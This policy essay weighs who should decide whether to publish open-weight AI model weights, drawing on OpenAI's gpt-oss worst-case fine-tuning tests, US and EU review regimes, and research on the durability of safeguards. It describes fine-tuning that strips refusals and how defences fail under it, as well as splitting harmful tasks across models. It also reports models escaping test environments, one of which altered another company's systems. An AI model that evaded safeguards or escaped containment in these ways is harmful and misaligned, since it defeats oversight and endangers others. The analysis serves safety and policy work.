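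Outsiders cannot check other parts of the decision. OpenAI published many test results, along with the advice it rejected and its reasons, which is more than a company has to do. It did not release the versions it had fine-tuned for harm, and doing so would have been reckless. Its decision not to disclose the thresholds is harder to excuse, because the number that triggers a "High" label need not help anyone build a weapon.

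OpenAI also had to approve METR's account before publication, and it asked for one material edit. METR had compared the published paper with an earlier draft to explain how OpenAI followed up on the request for clear thresholds. OpenAI considered the draft confidential, so METR removed the comparison. METR disclosed the edit and says its conclusions did not change, but readers lost some detail on the point that METR considered unresolved.

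DeepSeek promises that each model it publishes will come with a statement confirming that it has completed the assessment. The statement will name the risks covered, summarise the results, including any from outsiders, and explain the decision to publish. ChinaTechNews reports that the company relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits and does not commit to publishing its full analysis of safety margins. The public would therefore know that DeepSeek had found a sufficient margin for an L3 model but might not know how large it was, even though outsiders would most want to check the reasoning for such a model.

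### The conflict of interest

A developer that decides on its own release has a stake in the decision. By the time a model is ready for review, the company has paid for the training and may have announced a date. Publication brings users, customers and prestige, and a rival may be about to publish something similar. If somebody misuses the model, most of the harm falls on people outside the company, and the misuse may be hard to trace to the model. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, the Chinese business journalist 刘 (2026) doubts whether companies will keep their safety promises when these conflict with commercial interests.

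This matters even if everyone involved is honest. The evidence before a release is usually mixed, and someone who hopes for a particular answer can find respectable reasons for it. OpenAI chose who reviewed gpt-oss, which questions they could address and how much time there was to carry out their advice. Each choice had a practical justification, but together they made it unlikely that the review would end with an outsider telling the public that OpenAI should not publish the weights.

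Developers answer that they have taken steps against this. DeepSeek separates its evaluators from its release teams, and OpenAI and Thinking Machines brought in organisations with their own reputations to protect. Companies also have a selfish reason to be careful, because a disaster involving their model could ruin them. They sometimes accept delays. OpenAI held gpt-oss back for further tests, and 刘 mentions two more recent cases, in which OpenAI paused the training of internal models to meet its safety standards and Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January.

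These delays are evidence that safety concerns can override a schedule. They are weaker evidence on the most important question here, whether a company would permanently withhold the weights of a model it had built. A delay means losing weeks or months of business. A company such as DeepSeek that refused to publish could lose much of its appeal to users who choose it for its open weights, although it could still earn money by hosting the model. DeepSeek has now described when it would refuse, but its rules are days old and untested.

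Developers could reduce some of the conflict without giving up the decision. METR would prefer companies to publish their risk thresholds and keep them the same across models. Because new tests keep appearing, it suggests as a compromise that companies update the thresholds regularly and share them with the public or outside reviewers before any evaluation begins. A reviewer could then report whether the model had crossed a threshold, even if the test details had to stay secret. Companies could also let reviewers say, before the release and without company approval, whether they themselves would publish the model.

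Those changes would make it much harder for a company to break its own rules unnoticed. They would do less about rules that were too lenient from the start. A company could announce a threshold well above what its next model was likely to reach, follow it, and still publish a model that most outside experts would have held back.

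## The case for an independent decision before publication

Regulators don't let a drug company decide alone whether its new medicine is safe enough to sell, even though the company could withdraw it later. Supporters of an independent decision want at least as much caution with model weights, which nobody can withdraw once they are published. They don't think the developer's judgment should settle the matter, however honest and well informed it is, because the developer gains from publishing and other people would bear most of the harm.

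The principle needs a limit, because people often do irreversible things that affect strangers. An author can't recall every copy of a book either, and few people want an official to approve books. The scale of the harm could justify treating a model differently if it might help somebody start an epidemic or shut down a hospital's computers. The argument therefore applies only to models that might have such abilities.

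Some decisions about whether to publish a model's weights are already close. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting in biology, and it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Careful people could disagree about whether to publish a model with those scores, so it matters who makes the final decision.

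### How much power the outsider would have

Under mandatory outside testing, the developer still decides whether to publish but must get independent evidence first. A public advisory body would go further and advise the developer on whether to publish. The developer could ignore the advice, but customers and investors would know it had. The most demanding proposal would give a public body the power to delay or refuse publication.

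Required tests, public advice and a power to refuse publication address different failures. Required tests help when nobody has looked for a danger, and public advice helps when a developer has found one and plays it down. Only a power to refuse can stop a developer that knows the risk and has heard the objection but still wants to publish.

In 2024 NTIA recommended that the US government encourage independent or government audits, and require them where it had the legal authority.

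Anthropic also wants safety testing before release to be mandatory for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests Amodei proposed in the company's July 2026 statement would cover hacking, biological risk and alignment, which roughly means whether a model does what its developers intend. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights, although some people have accused it of wanting one, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Amodei thinks open weights potentially carry more risk, but he wants tests to establish whether they do and whether developers can reduce it. He mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training methods that might make open models safer.

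Amodei does not say who should run the tests or what should happen when a model fails. If failing blocks publication, mandatory testing becomes a power to refuse publication, and whoever sets the pass mark holds that power. If it doesn't, a developer could still publish the weights of a model that failed.

### What developers test now

The best evidence that developers need outside pressure comes from RAND, an American research organisation. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing evaluation practices mostly suit closed models and fail to account for risks specific to open weights. They propose four "proportional evaluation" approaches (PE1 to PE4). They then systematically reviewed how developers had evaluated the open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026.

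The review covered 37 model families, or groups of related models. Only one family met all four criteria, and most met none.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that few developers test their open-weight models under malicious fine-tuning, and that researchers still don't know how to estimate the worst case rigorously. Testing is probably rare partly because the methods are new. The tests also cost money, and a company that wants to publish may have little to gain from the results.

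The RAND figures describe how developers test, not how dangerous their models are. Some of the 36 families that fell short may be too weak to do much harm. The figures therefore give more direct support to a duty to test than to a power to refuse publication, since a developer that had done all the tests might well use the results sensibly. The duty would also have to vary with the model. Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, want evaluations to give meaningful information about risk without an excessive burden, and the full set of worst-case tests would be excessive for a model far weaker than those already in circulation.

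### An American review that leaves out open models

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a government review of powerful models before release. The order told several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. According to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "trusted partners", the organisations that get early access. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that an unsigned draft had set the period at 90 days.

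Developers take part voluntarily under President Trump's executive order on reviewing AI models, and the government cannot use the order to refuse a release. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause that bars reading the order as authorising "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

The law firm Latham & Watkins pointed out that the order did not define a covered frontier model. On August 4 the White House showed companies a framework that defined the term. Axios' *Scoop* reported that the framework covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Open models are exempt, and the framework includes a statement that nothing in it should restrict them after release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost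 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption.

The United States therefore reviews models that their developers can still switch off and exempts the ones they can't. Safety alone doesn't easily explain this. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, suggests in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that the administration fears a few companies with closed models dominating AI more than it fears Chinese competition.

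The exemption may not last. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) cited people familiar with the framework who said that open models might face review later if their capabilities jumped. The White House had still not published the framework on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so the public could not check whether officials had revised the exemption. A revised framework that kept the order's benchmarks could still miss a model that was dangerous in biology, because those benchmarks measure hacking.

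### MacCarthy's case against the exemption

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) contains the fullest criticism of the exemption. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that a company's duty to reduce the risks of its model should not depend on a separate business decision to publish the weights. He attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association against possible restrictions on Chinese models, which he argues "overshot its mark".

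MacCarthy's best example is Meta. During a hacking test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because an outside testing company had set up the test incorrectly, and the model altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of a newer version, Muse Spark 1.2. The exemption would let it do so without a review, even though it could never recall the weights. MacCarthy adds that Kimi K3, an open model, also escaped its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems.

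Defenders of the exemption can reply that reviewing open models is pointless because people will strip out the safeguards anyway. MacCarthy answers that closed models can also lose their safeguards, through fine-tuning or through distillation (training another model on their outputs). This is true, but the developer of a closed model has more control, because it can inspect fine-tuning data and cut off a customer.

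In a worst-case test, testers examine the model with its safeguards removed. If they find nothing dangerous, it matters much less that other people can remove the safeguards too. If they do find something dangerous, the ease of removing the safeguards is a reason to withhold the weights.

### What European law requires

The European Union requires testing for some models, including open ones. Its AI Act has imposed duties on the developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The Act exempts open-source models from some of the paperwork, such as documentation for businesses that build on them. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains that a model loses this exemption if it counts as having "systemic risk". According to *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026), the developer must then evaluate the model, test it adversarially,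 report serious incidents and keep it secure.

The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, and the European Commission can designate other models. This threshold may miss some important open models. OpenAI used 2.1 million processor hours to train gpt-oss-120b. If each chip performed 400 trillion calculations a second, a typical speed for such hardware, the total was about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, less than a third of the threshold.

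A Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that developers who follow it are presumed to comply with the Act. The Code requires tests that draw out what a model can do in practice. It also asks signatories to bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company searches for evaluators and finds none. The EU therefore expects outside testing in many cases but does not guarantee it.

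Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate a model itself and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

These are serious powers over a hosted model, but a recall does little about weights people have already downloaded. The developer does not need the Commission's approval before publishing. A large fine may still deter a company from publishing carelessly, provided it has business in Europe to lose.

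### Whether reviewers could do the job

OpenAI argued in 2025 that few outside organisations could run large worst-case tests. A new public office would have to compete with AI companies for the people who can. Axios reported that, under the American framework, officials from various parts of the administration will take part in reviews, with no single office in charge. This makes it harder to build experience or to hold anyone responsible for a bad decision.

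But a reviewer doesn't need to be able to test models as well as the developer can. Drug regulators mostly examine trials that the companies ran, and they can demand another trial when the first was poor. An AI reviewer with the same power could have required OpenAI to run the tests that METR could only recommend. Governments can also recruit their own testers, as Britain has done for its AI Security Institute.

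The weakness of the science is a harder objection to answer. Nobody can yet rigorously estimate a model's worst-case behaviour, so a reviewer would sometimes block a safe model. But the developer has the same poor evidence and would sometimes publish a dangerous one. Choosing who decides partly means choosing which mistake to risk, and the case for an independent reviewer is stronger when the danger is mass death than when it is a rise in ordinary fraud.

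### Capture by either side

Critics also fear capture, in which the companies subject to a rule come to control it. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and others warn that safety rules could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that companies with closed models stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that Anthropic sells models to the US government and for defence, and the firm sees Anthropic's warnings about China as more about American policy than safety.

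Amodei's proposal partly addresses this by applying the same requirement to open and closed models and exempting weak ones. It would still favour closed companies somewhat, even if every reviewer were fair, because a model with a dangerous ability might pass if its developer hosts it behind filters and monitoring, but fail if the developer wants to publish the weights.

Open developers and their suppliers lobby too, and if MacCarthy is right, they have already won an exemption, so leaving the decision to politics doesn't avoid capture. Fixed criteria offer some protection against both sides. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), for example, suspends the release of any model that crosses a red line in a particular area of risk until someone re-evaluates it. If reviewers had to apply a public rule like that and explain any exception, outsiders could more easily see when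 reviewers had favoured a company.

### Secret rules and the right to appeal

The American process currently offers little of this protection, because both the benchmarks and the framework are secret. Xinhua, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the White House and developers might disagree about what "state-of-the-art" means. A company could then be unsure whether the government expected to see its model.

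Some secrecy is reasonable. Publishing detailed test questions about weapons could help people who want to cause harm, and a developer that had seen the questions could train its model to do well on them. Publishing the general criteria, the deadline and the names of the responsible officials doesn't carry the same risks. A reviewer could also publish a short explanation of each decision and give the developer the confidential details.

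The developer would then need somewhere to appeal. The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to switch off two hosted models shows why. The Next Web describes it as the first export control aimed at specific AI models instead of chips. Anthropic called the order disproportionate, saying that other companies' models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same ability. It also warned that the precedent could stop every leading developer from launching new models. Anthropic may have been wrong about the risk, but a developer should be able to put this kind of argument to someone other than the official who made the decision.

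The episode also weakens the claim that developers are freer without a formal review. The US government stopped two models with a law written for other purposes. MacCarthy calls the new framework "voluntary in name only" because companies that refuse to cooperate have to worry about export controls. A statute that listed the grounds for refusal, set a deadline and provided for appeals might give developers more certainty than they have now.

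### Legal limits on stopping publication

A power to refuse would face a constitutional challenge in the United States. American courts are deeply suspicious of "prior restraint", in which the government forbids a publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of federal appeals judges applied this principle when it held that the government could not require a mathematician to get a licence before publishing the source code of encryption software. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final ruling.

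Courts might treat weights differently from source code, which programmers write and read to exchange ideas. Nobody can read the billions of numbers in a model, so a judge could reasonably regard them as more like a machine than an essay. But researchers do publish weights as part of their scientific work, and the law is unsettled.

Congress might improve a review law's chances in court by adopting the safeguards the Supreme Court required in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Court held that a censor must decide within a short, fixed period, go promptly to court to defend a ban, and bear the burden of proof. Reviewing open weights on those terms would also answer much of the complaint about appeals. But if the government had to prove the danger, it might lose when the evidence was uncertain, which is when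 supporters of review most want caution.

Mandatory testing and public advice are easier to defend because neither forbids publication, as long as the testing doesn't take too long. There may also be ways to encourage review without requiring it. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a "safe harbor" for open weights. In law, a safe harbor usually protects people from liability if they meet stated conditions, and an outside test could be one of them. That would give careful developers a reason to accept review, but it would have little effect on developers who don't fear being sued.

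### Developers in other countries

A national reviewer has no authority over a laboratory abroad. The American framework relies on companies that want good relations with the US government. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework was never going to be the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. American officials have considered other measures, including an order that would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Such measures can limit how American companies use a foreign model, but its developer will already have published the weights.

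MacCarthy nevertheless wants the government to ban open models that fail a safety assessment. He compares the ban to gun laws, which he credits with improving public safety in many countries even though some criminals break them. People usually get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and a US ban could apply to all these companies.

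He is probably right that a ban would put off ordinary businesses and casual users. It would work best against very large models, because few people own enough hardware to run one privately. It would do much less about a model as easy to run as gpt-oss-120b, because a determined attacker could get a copy from a server in a country that ignored the ban.

MacCarthy accepts that closing this gap requires international cooperation, above all with China. He notes that the two countries already work together against online child abuse networks and scam centres. He also wants the United States to make a safety review a condition of access to its market for every model, foreign or domestic. Exempting open models would give up that leverage. Market access is a weaker lever over a company that mainly gives its weights away than over one that sells hosted access to American customers. A Chinese developer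 might still accept common tests for its own reasons, since DeepSeek's policy already provides for withholding the weights of its most dangerous models.

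## Can tests before release show what others will do with the weights?

Testers can badly underestimate what people could do with a model's weights if they test only the version to be released. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports how two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss did on long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released version scored about 0% because it refused to answer. A private copy that OpenAI had trained to comply and to do better at biology scored higher than human experts, who scored roughly 20%.

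A test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. A good score shows that the model can do a task, but a bad score is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the model may have refused, the testers may have used it clumsily, or it may have lacked a tool or some training that other people could supply. The developer of a hosted model controls most of the ways to improve its performance, but anyone who has the weights can try them all.

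A worst-case test narrows the gap, because the testers do some of the attacker's work before release. The result is still a lower bound on what attackers could achieve, since somebody may later do that work better. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told a Canadian parliamentary committee in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. He is right if he means proof, but regulators approve medicines without proof that they are harmless. A reviewer of model weights could likewise settle for good reasons to think that a capable attacker would fail.

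### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

OpenAI tested whether an attacker could train gpt-oss-120b up to the company's "High" level in biology or hacking. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI did not run the same experiment for a third danger, that the model might speed up AI research. It thought gpt-oss was far from High in that area and that a little more training was unlikely to change this.

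OpenAI imagined a strong attacker with technical skill, good equipment, the ability to gather specialist training data, and at least a million dollars to spend on computing. The only limit it assumed was that the attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, since anyone who could would have little use for the weights. The researchers acted as this attacker, using OpenAI's own training system.

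They first trained a version that refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general scientific ability. For biology, they then trained the model further with a web browser and specialist material. They added practice in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, because in early experiments the model was furthest behind human experts at that task. They compared the result with a version of o3 that did not refuse, and with three open models: DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

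The table shows how the altered model did on the four main biology tests, according to Wallace and colleagues and OpenAI's model card. The percentages are the experts' scores.

| Test | Against human experts | Against o3 | Against the other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on creating a biological threat | Above (20%) | Below | About level with all three |
| Practical knowledge that experts rarely write down | Below (80%) | One point above | About level with Kimi K2 |
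| ProtocolQA, on errors in published procedures | Below (54%) | Below | Slightly above R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench, on errors in unpublished procedures | Below (36.4%) | Below | Clearly above all three |

The altered model knew a great deal of biology but was much worse at working out why an experiment had failed. OpenAI gave this weakness a lot of weight and also noted that gpt-oss cannot read images, which limits its use in a laboratory. On four automated tests from SecureBio, the altered model did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than R1 with a browser.

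The comparison with other open models probably exaggerates what gpt-oss adds. OpenAI did not give R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 the same extra training, so an attacker could have got more capability out of them than the tests showed. The comparison with o3 is less reassuring because o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High, may not have been far below it. OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

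Training made much less difference to hacking. The researchers used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. They gave the model a web browser and blocked sites that contained solutions, but in 74% of attempts it never tried to browse. On professional-level challenges it had not seen before, it improved so little that chance could explain the difference. In OpenAI's model card, it scored three points below o3. The researchers also tested models on five simulated networks, where a model has to chain several steps into a complete attack. Without hints, every model, including o3, scored zero on these networks.

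The gain was small partly because the original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures also had little to do with hacking knowledge. It misjudged how long commands would take, mishandled its tools, and gave up too soon on approaches that were working.

OpenAI's advisers rated the altered versions below High, and the company published the weights, although Wallace and colleagues accepted that gpt-oss might add a little to what open models could do in biology. The researchers used fairly small training sets and simple tools. They call their estimates noisy and acknowledge that longer training might have brought out more capability.

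### The choice of attacker changes the answer

OpenAI's definition of High in biology concerns novices, but the attacker in its experiments was an expert with a large budget. This makes sense because the person who alters a model may not be the one who misuses it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that someone who fine-tunes a model for harm can pass it on, so one skilled team could supply many unskilled users. A test in which a novice had to alter the model would miss this danger.

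Developers often don't state their assumptions about attackers. James Zhang, who wrote the threat actor taxonomy as a master's project at Tsinghua University, surveyed the safety policies of 12 developers in April 2026. Magic, an AI start-up, was fairly specific, describing an attacker who has the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months, and $1 million of computing. Other companies wrote about "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" attackers without defining the terms, and some did not describe an attacker at all. If two developers test against different attackers without saying so, nobody can meaningfully compare their results.

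Zhang proposes that, before testing, developers describe each attacker by six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time. Each attribute has four or five levels. Money, for example, runs from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time from less than a day to more than six months.

One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised graduate researcher trained in microbiology, with access to a university laboratory, several months to work and less than $1,000. This person already knows the biology and mainly needs help with planning, so a reviewer would learn little from quizzing the model on biological facts. Another is a group of five criminals who are fairly good with AI and have more money but only a few days. They know little about their target, so a reviewer should test how much the model speeds up their research. A developer that called both attackers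 "moderately capable" might use the same test for both.

The number of attempts an attacker can make also affects whether a model should count as capable of a task. A model that succeeds at a hacking task once in 20 tries on average has about a 46% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 independent tries, the number OpenAI used in its hacking tests. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model OpenAI tested would need 367 tries per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional-level challenges. An attacker looking for flaws in open-source code on a private machine could make that many attempts unnoticed, but someone trying to break into a live system would probably set off an alarm long before then.

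Past attacks give some idea of which budgets are realistic. Zhang cites a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in today's money. OpenAI's imagined attacker could spend at least 20 times that on computing alone. But Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo underground with sarin in 1995, spent about $69 million on its sarin programme. A test budget that covers almost every known plot would still be less than a group like that could spend.

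Reviewers need not always assume the richest possible attacker. A government with a large weapons programme might train its own model, so testing against it would show little about what publication adds. The people who matter most are those who could alter a model but not build one. Their number depends partly on the model's size. According to the risk framework, the largest open models need so much hardware that mainly well-funded groups could misuse them, whereas gpt-oss-120b runs on a single data-centre processor.

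Nobody has yet shown that the taxonomy makes tests more accurate. Zhang built it from published work on terrorism, weapons and computer crime, and ran no experiments with it. It also describes one attacker at a time, so a reviewer would have to fill it in twice to cover both the expert who alters a model and the novice who uses it.

Most tests also leave out the human user. Zhang describes a March 2026 study in which novices answered biosecurity questions with or without help from leading AI models. Those with the models were about four times as accurate as those who had only internet search. Answering questions is easier than working in a laboratory, but such studies come closer than tests of the model alone to measuring what a model adds to a person's abilities.

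### How well built-in safeguards last

Reviewers would have less to worry about if the safeguards developers build into the weights could survive fine-tuning. The most promising method is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training text, so that an attacker has nothing to uncover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance*.

The team trained several small language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. One learned from the full collection of text. For others, the team removed documents that might teach dangerous biology. They searched for suspicious keywords and, in one version, had another model check some of the documents the search flagged. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed.

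The team then asked the models about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A model could get 46% of the standard questions right just by always choosing the longest of the four answers. So the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a format in which the model never saw the choices side by side.

In that second format, the filtered models did no better than chance. They matched the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. When the researchers then tried to teach them the missing biology, the filtered models showed substantial resistance for up to 10,000 training steps, or about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). That was more than ten times as much training as defences added to a finished model had withstood. Harmless fine-tuning on encyclopaedia articles did not bring the knowledge back, although it quickly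 weakened another defence, called circuit breaking.

The protection failed when the researchers put the information in the prompt. A filtered model answered 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts well when it received the relevant abstract with each question. Circuit breaking, which disrupts how a model processes a chosen topic, prevented this. But no defence or combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

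How much this matters depends on what an attacker can find. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if the text is easy to look up, a person could read it without the model's help. But Casper and colleagues, who include both lead authors of *Deep Ignorance*, note that human experts search for technical information better than novices do. Models that know more about a subject may also search it better, in which case a filtered model with a search engine would still be less useful to an attacker than an unfiltered one. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

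OpenAI's results with filtering were less encouraging. For gpt-oss, it removed hazardous material from the training data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found no clear difference in biological ability between gpt-oss and o4-mini, which was trained without the same reduction. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of a filter matter a great deal, but developers often don't publish how much they removed. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were far smaller and less capable than gpt-oss, so their results may not carry over to leading models.

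Filtering may also work less well against hacking than against biological weapons. Casper and colleagues list hacking as an open problem for the method, because attackers and defenders use much of the same knowledge. A developer that removed everything useful to an attacker would probably also make the model worse at finding and fixing security flaws.

Defences tend to look stronger when their inventors test them. Casper and colleagues report that inventors often describe a defence as withstanding thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning. When other teams attacked such defences, even the best lasted only several hundred fine-tuning steps. One step usually covers several examples, so the difference is smaller than these figures suggest. *Deep Ignorance* used 16 examples per step, so 300 such steps would cover 4,800 examples. But some defences failed within dozens of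 steps, and those that lasted longer often damaged the model's general knowledge or fluency.

Tests of a defence may not show how well it will hold up after release, partly because its inventors choose which attacks to run, and small changes in an attack can decide whether it works. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) studies a defence that protects a small, safety-critical part of a model. It states that its experiments exclude attackers who remove, replace or retrain that part, on the grounds that this takes far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. That is a reasonable way to study attacks that need few resources, but a reviewer deciding on publication also has to consider attackers who have more.

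The 10,000-step result in *Deep Ignorance* comes from the defence's inventors too. They ran longer attacks than earlier studies had and published their models for others to test, which makes the result more credible. Even so, their attacks took only about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would have more trouble finding good training data than paying for the computing. The dataset and questions they worked from cost more than $200,000 to produce. They say nobody yet understands how much effort it would take to assemble truly dangerous material, or how well a model would learn from it.

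### What no review window can cover

Reviewers can try only the methods that exist while they are testing, but people will keep using the weights for years. For example, gpt-oss failed many hacking tasks because it managed time and tools poorly, and better software around a model can fix some of these failures without changing the weights. Such software can divide a job among several copies of the model and keep track of what each has done. Other researchers had already found that this improved results, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up was simpler.

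Fine-tuning methods will also improve, and reviewers already can't try every version. Casper and colleagues point out that the choice of data, the length of training and many technical settings affect the result, and that nobody knows which combinations a reviewer can safely skip. Most studies of durable safeguards look only at fine-tuning, but other changes, such as merging the model with another or compressing it, can also weaken safeguards. Someone may make a model more dangerous without intending any harm, as in METR's example of a biology start-up that publishes an improved version.

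Attackers can also combine models. OpenAI was somewhat reassured that gpt-oss cannot read images, but a second model could describe a photograph to it. An attacker might also split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and send the hardest ones to a better hosted model. OpenAI partly allowed for this by using the unrestricted o3 as a rough upper limit on what attackers could get from hosted models, but it could not account for models that did not exist yet.

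Publishing a model can also create risks in other companies' products. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attackers may be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Testing the open model's own abilities would not reveal this risk. Özcan and colleagues warn that nobody systematically tracks or evaluates these models in advance, so people may discover that one has crossed a dangerous threshold only after somebody has misused it.

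### Which results can justify a decision

A worst-case test can justify refusing to publish a model's weights on its own if the testers use methods and money that a real attacker might have and get dangerous help from the model. Other people can then do the same, and no later discovery will make the model less capable. But the test has to measure something close to real harm, which a multiple-choice quiz rarely does, and the help has to go beyond what people can already get elsewhere.

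Being able to remove a model's refusals does not by itself justify withholding its weights. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so withholding every model whose refusals can be removed would rule out all open releases, including those of models too weak to do much harm.

Low scores are harder to interpret. They support approval if the testers were at least as skilled and well funded as the attackers they had in mind, and if further effort had stopped raising the scores much. The gpt-oss hacking results came fairly close to meeting these conditions. The researchers tried several other ways of improving the model, and none added more than four percentage points. The biology results supported approval less strongly, because the altered model beat the experts on one test and o3 on another. In biology, the case for publication depended more on the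 comparison with models already public.

That comparison should remain useful as techniques improve. A new tool or a better way of fine-tuning will probably improve R1 and Kimi K2 as well as gpt-oss, so a model that adds little now will probably still add little next year, whereas a model that scores below a fixed danger threshold now may later exceed it. But like DeepSeek's lower tiers, the comparison doesn't help if the whole group is becoming dangerous, which Wallace and colleagues warn could happen in small steps.

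Neither refusal rates nor a developer's own tests of how long its safeguards last can justify approval. A reviewer can count filtered training data somewhat in a model's favor if outsiders have tried and failed to restore the missing knowledge, both by fine-tuning the model and by giving it the relevant documents. The encouraging results in *Deep Ignorance* concern biology, so a reviewer shouldn't assume that filtering works as well against hacking.

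Many results will fall between these cases, with the model still somewhat below the danger threshold after a serious attempt to push it over. The reviewer then has to guess how much better attackers will become. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends more caution for open models than for hosted ones.

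## How can reviewers get deep access without losing the weights?

To run a worst-case test, reviewers have to alter a model that its developer hasn't yet decided to publish. Giving them more freedom to do this increases the number of people and machines that could lose the weights. However, reviewers can use the weights in nearly every way that matters without being able to copy them.

### Why questions and answers are not enough

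*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest argument for deep access. With black-box access, auditors can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. They can't try every input, so they have to guess which ones matter and may miss a failure that only an unusual input would trigger.

Auditors who can examine a model's internals can search for failures more systematically. Suppose they want to know whether a model changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. They can find examples by asking it questions, but they can't show that it never happens. If they find that the model's internal calculations don't represent the user's politics, they have much stronger evidence that it doesn't. These methods are still imperfect, and for open-weight models, being able to fine-tune the model matters more.

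*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and notes that it works the same way for any model, carries fewer risks than deeper access, and shows how the system would behave in practice. These are good reasons to start with black-box tests. But once the weights are public, other people can make their own versions of the model, which may behave differently from the one tested.

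Casper and colleagues list the kind of access each test needs. Auditors could run every test of the model itself, including fine-tuning, through an interface that carries out their instructions but doesn't let them copy the weights. Such an interface would largely resolve the dilemma, but nobody has yet worked out how to make one that is comprehensive, flexible and secure. Some other checks need information about how the developer built the model, such as its training data and code.

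### From hosted testing to handing over the file

Hosted testing exposes the weights least, because nobody outside the developer gains a way to copy them. Reviewers also need little more than accounts, computing time and a version of the model that doesn't refuse. But they can't train the model themselves, so the result depends on how hard the developer tried when it altered the model.

A fine-tuning service lets reviewers fine-tune the model themselves without receiving the weights. They send in training data, the developer's servers train a private copy, and the reviewers question it through the same interface. OpenAI has sold such a service for GPT-3.5. A commercial service would need changes for a review, because it may block the harmful data that reviewers have to use and may offer only a few training methods.

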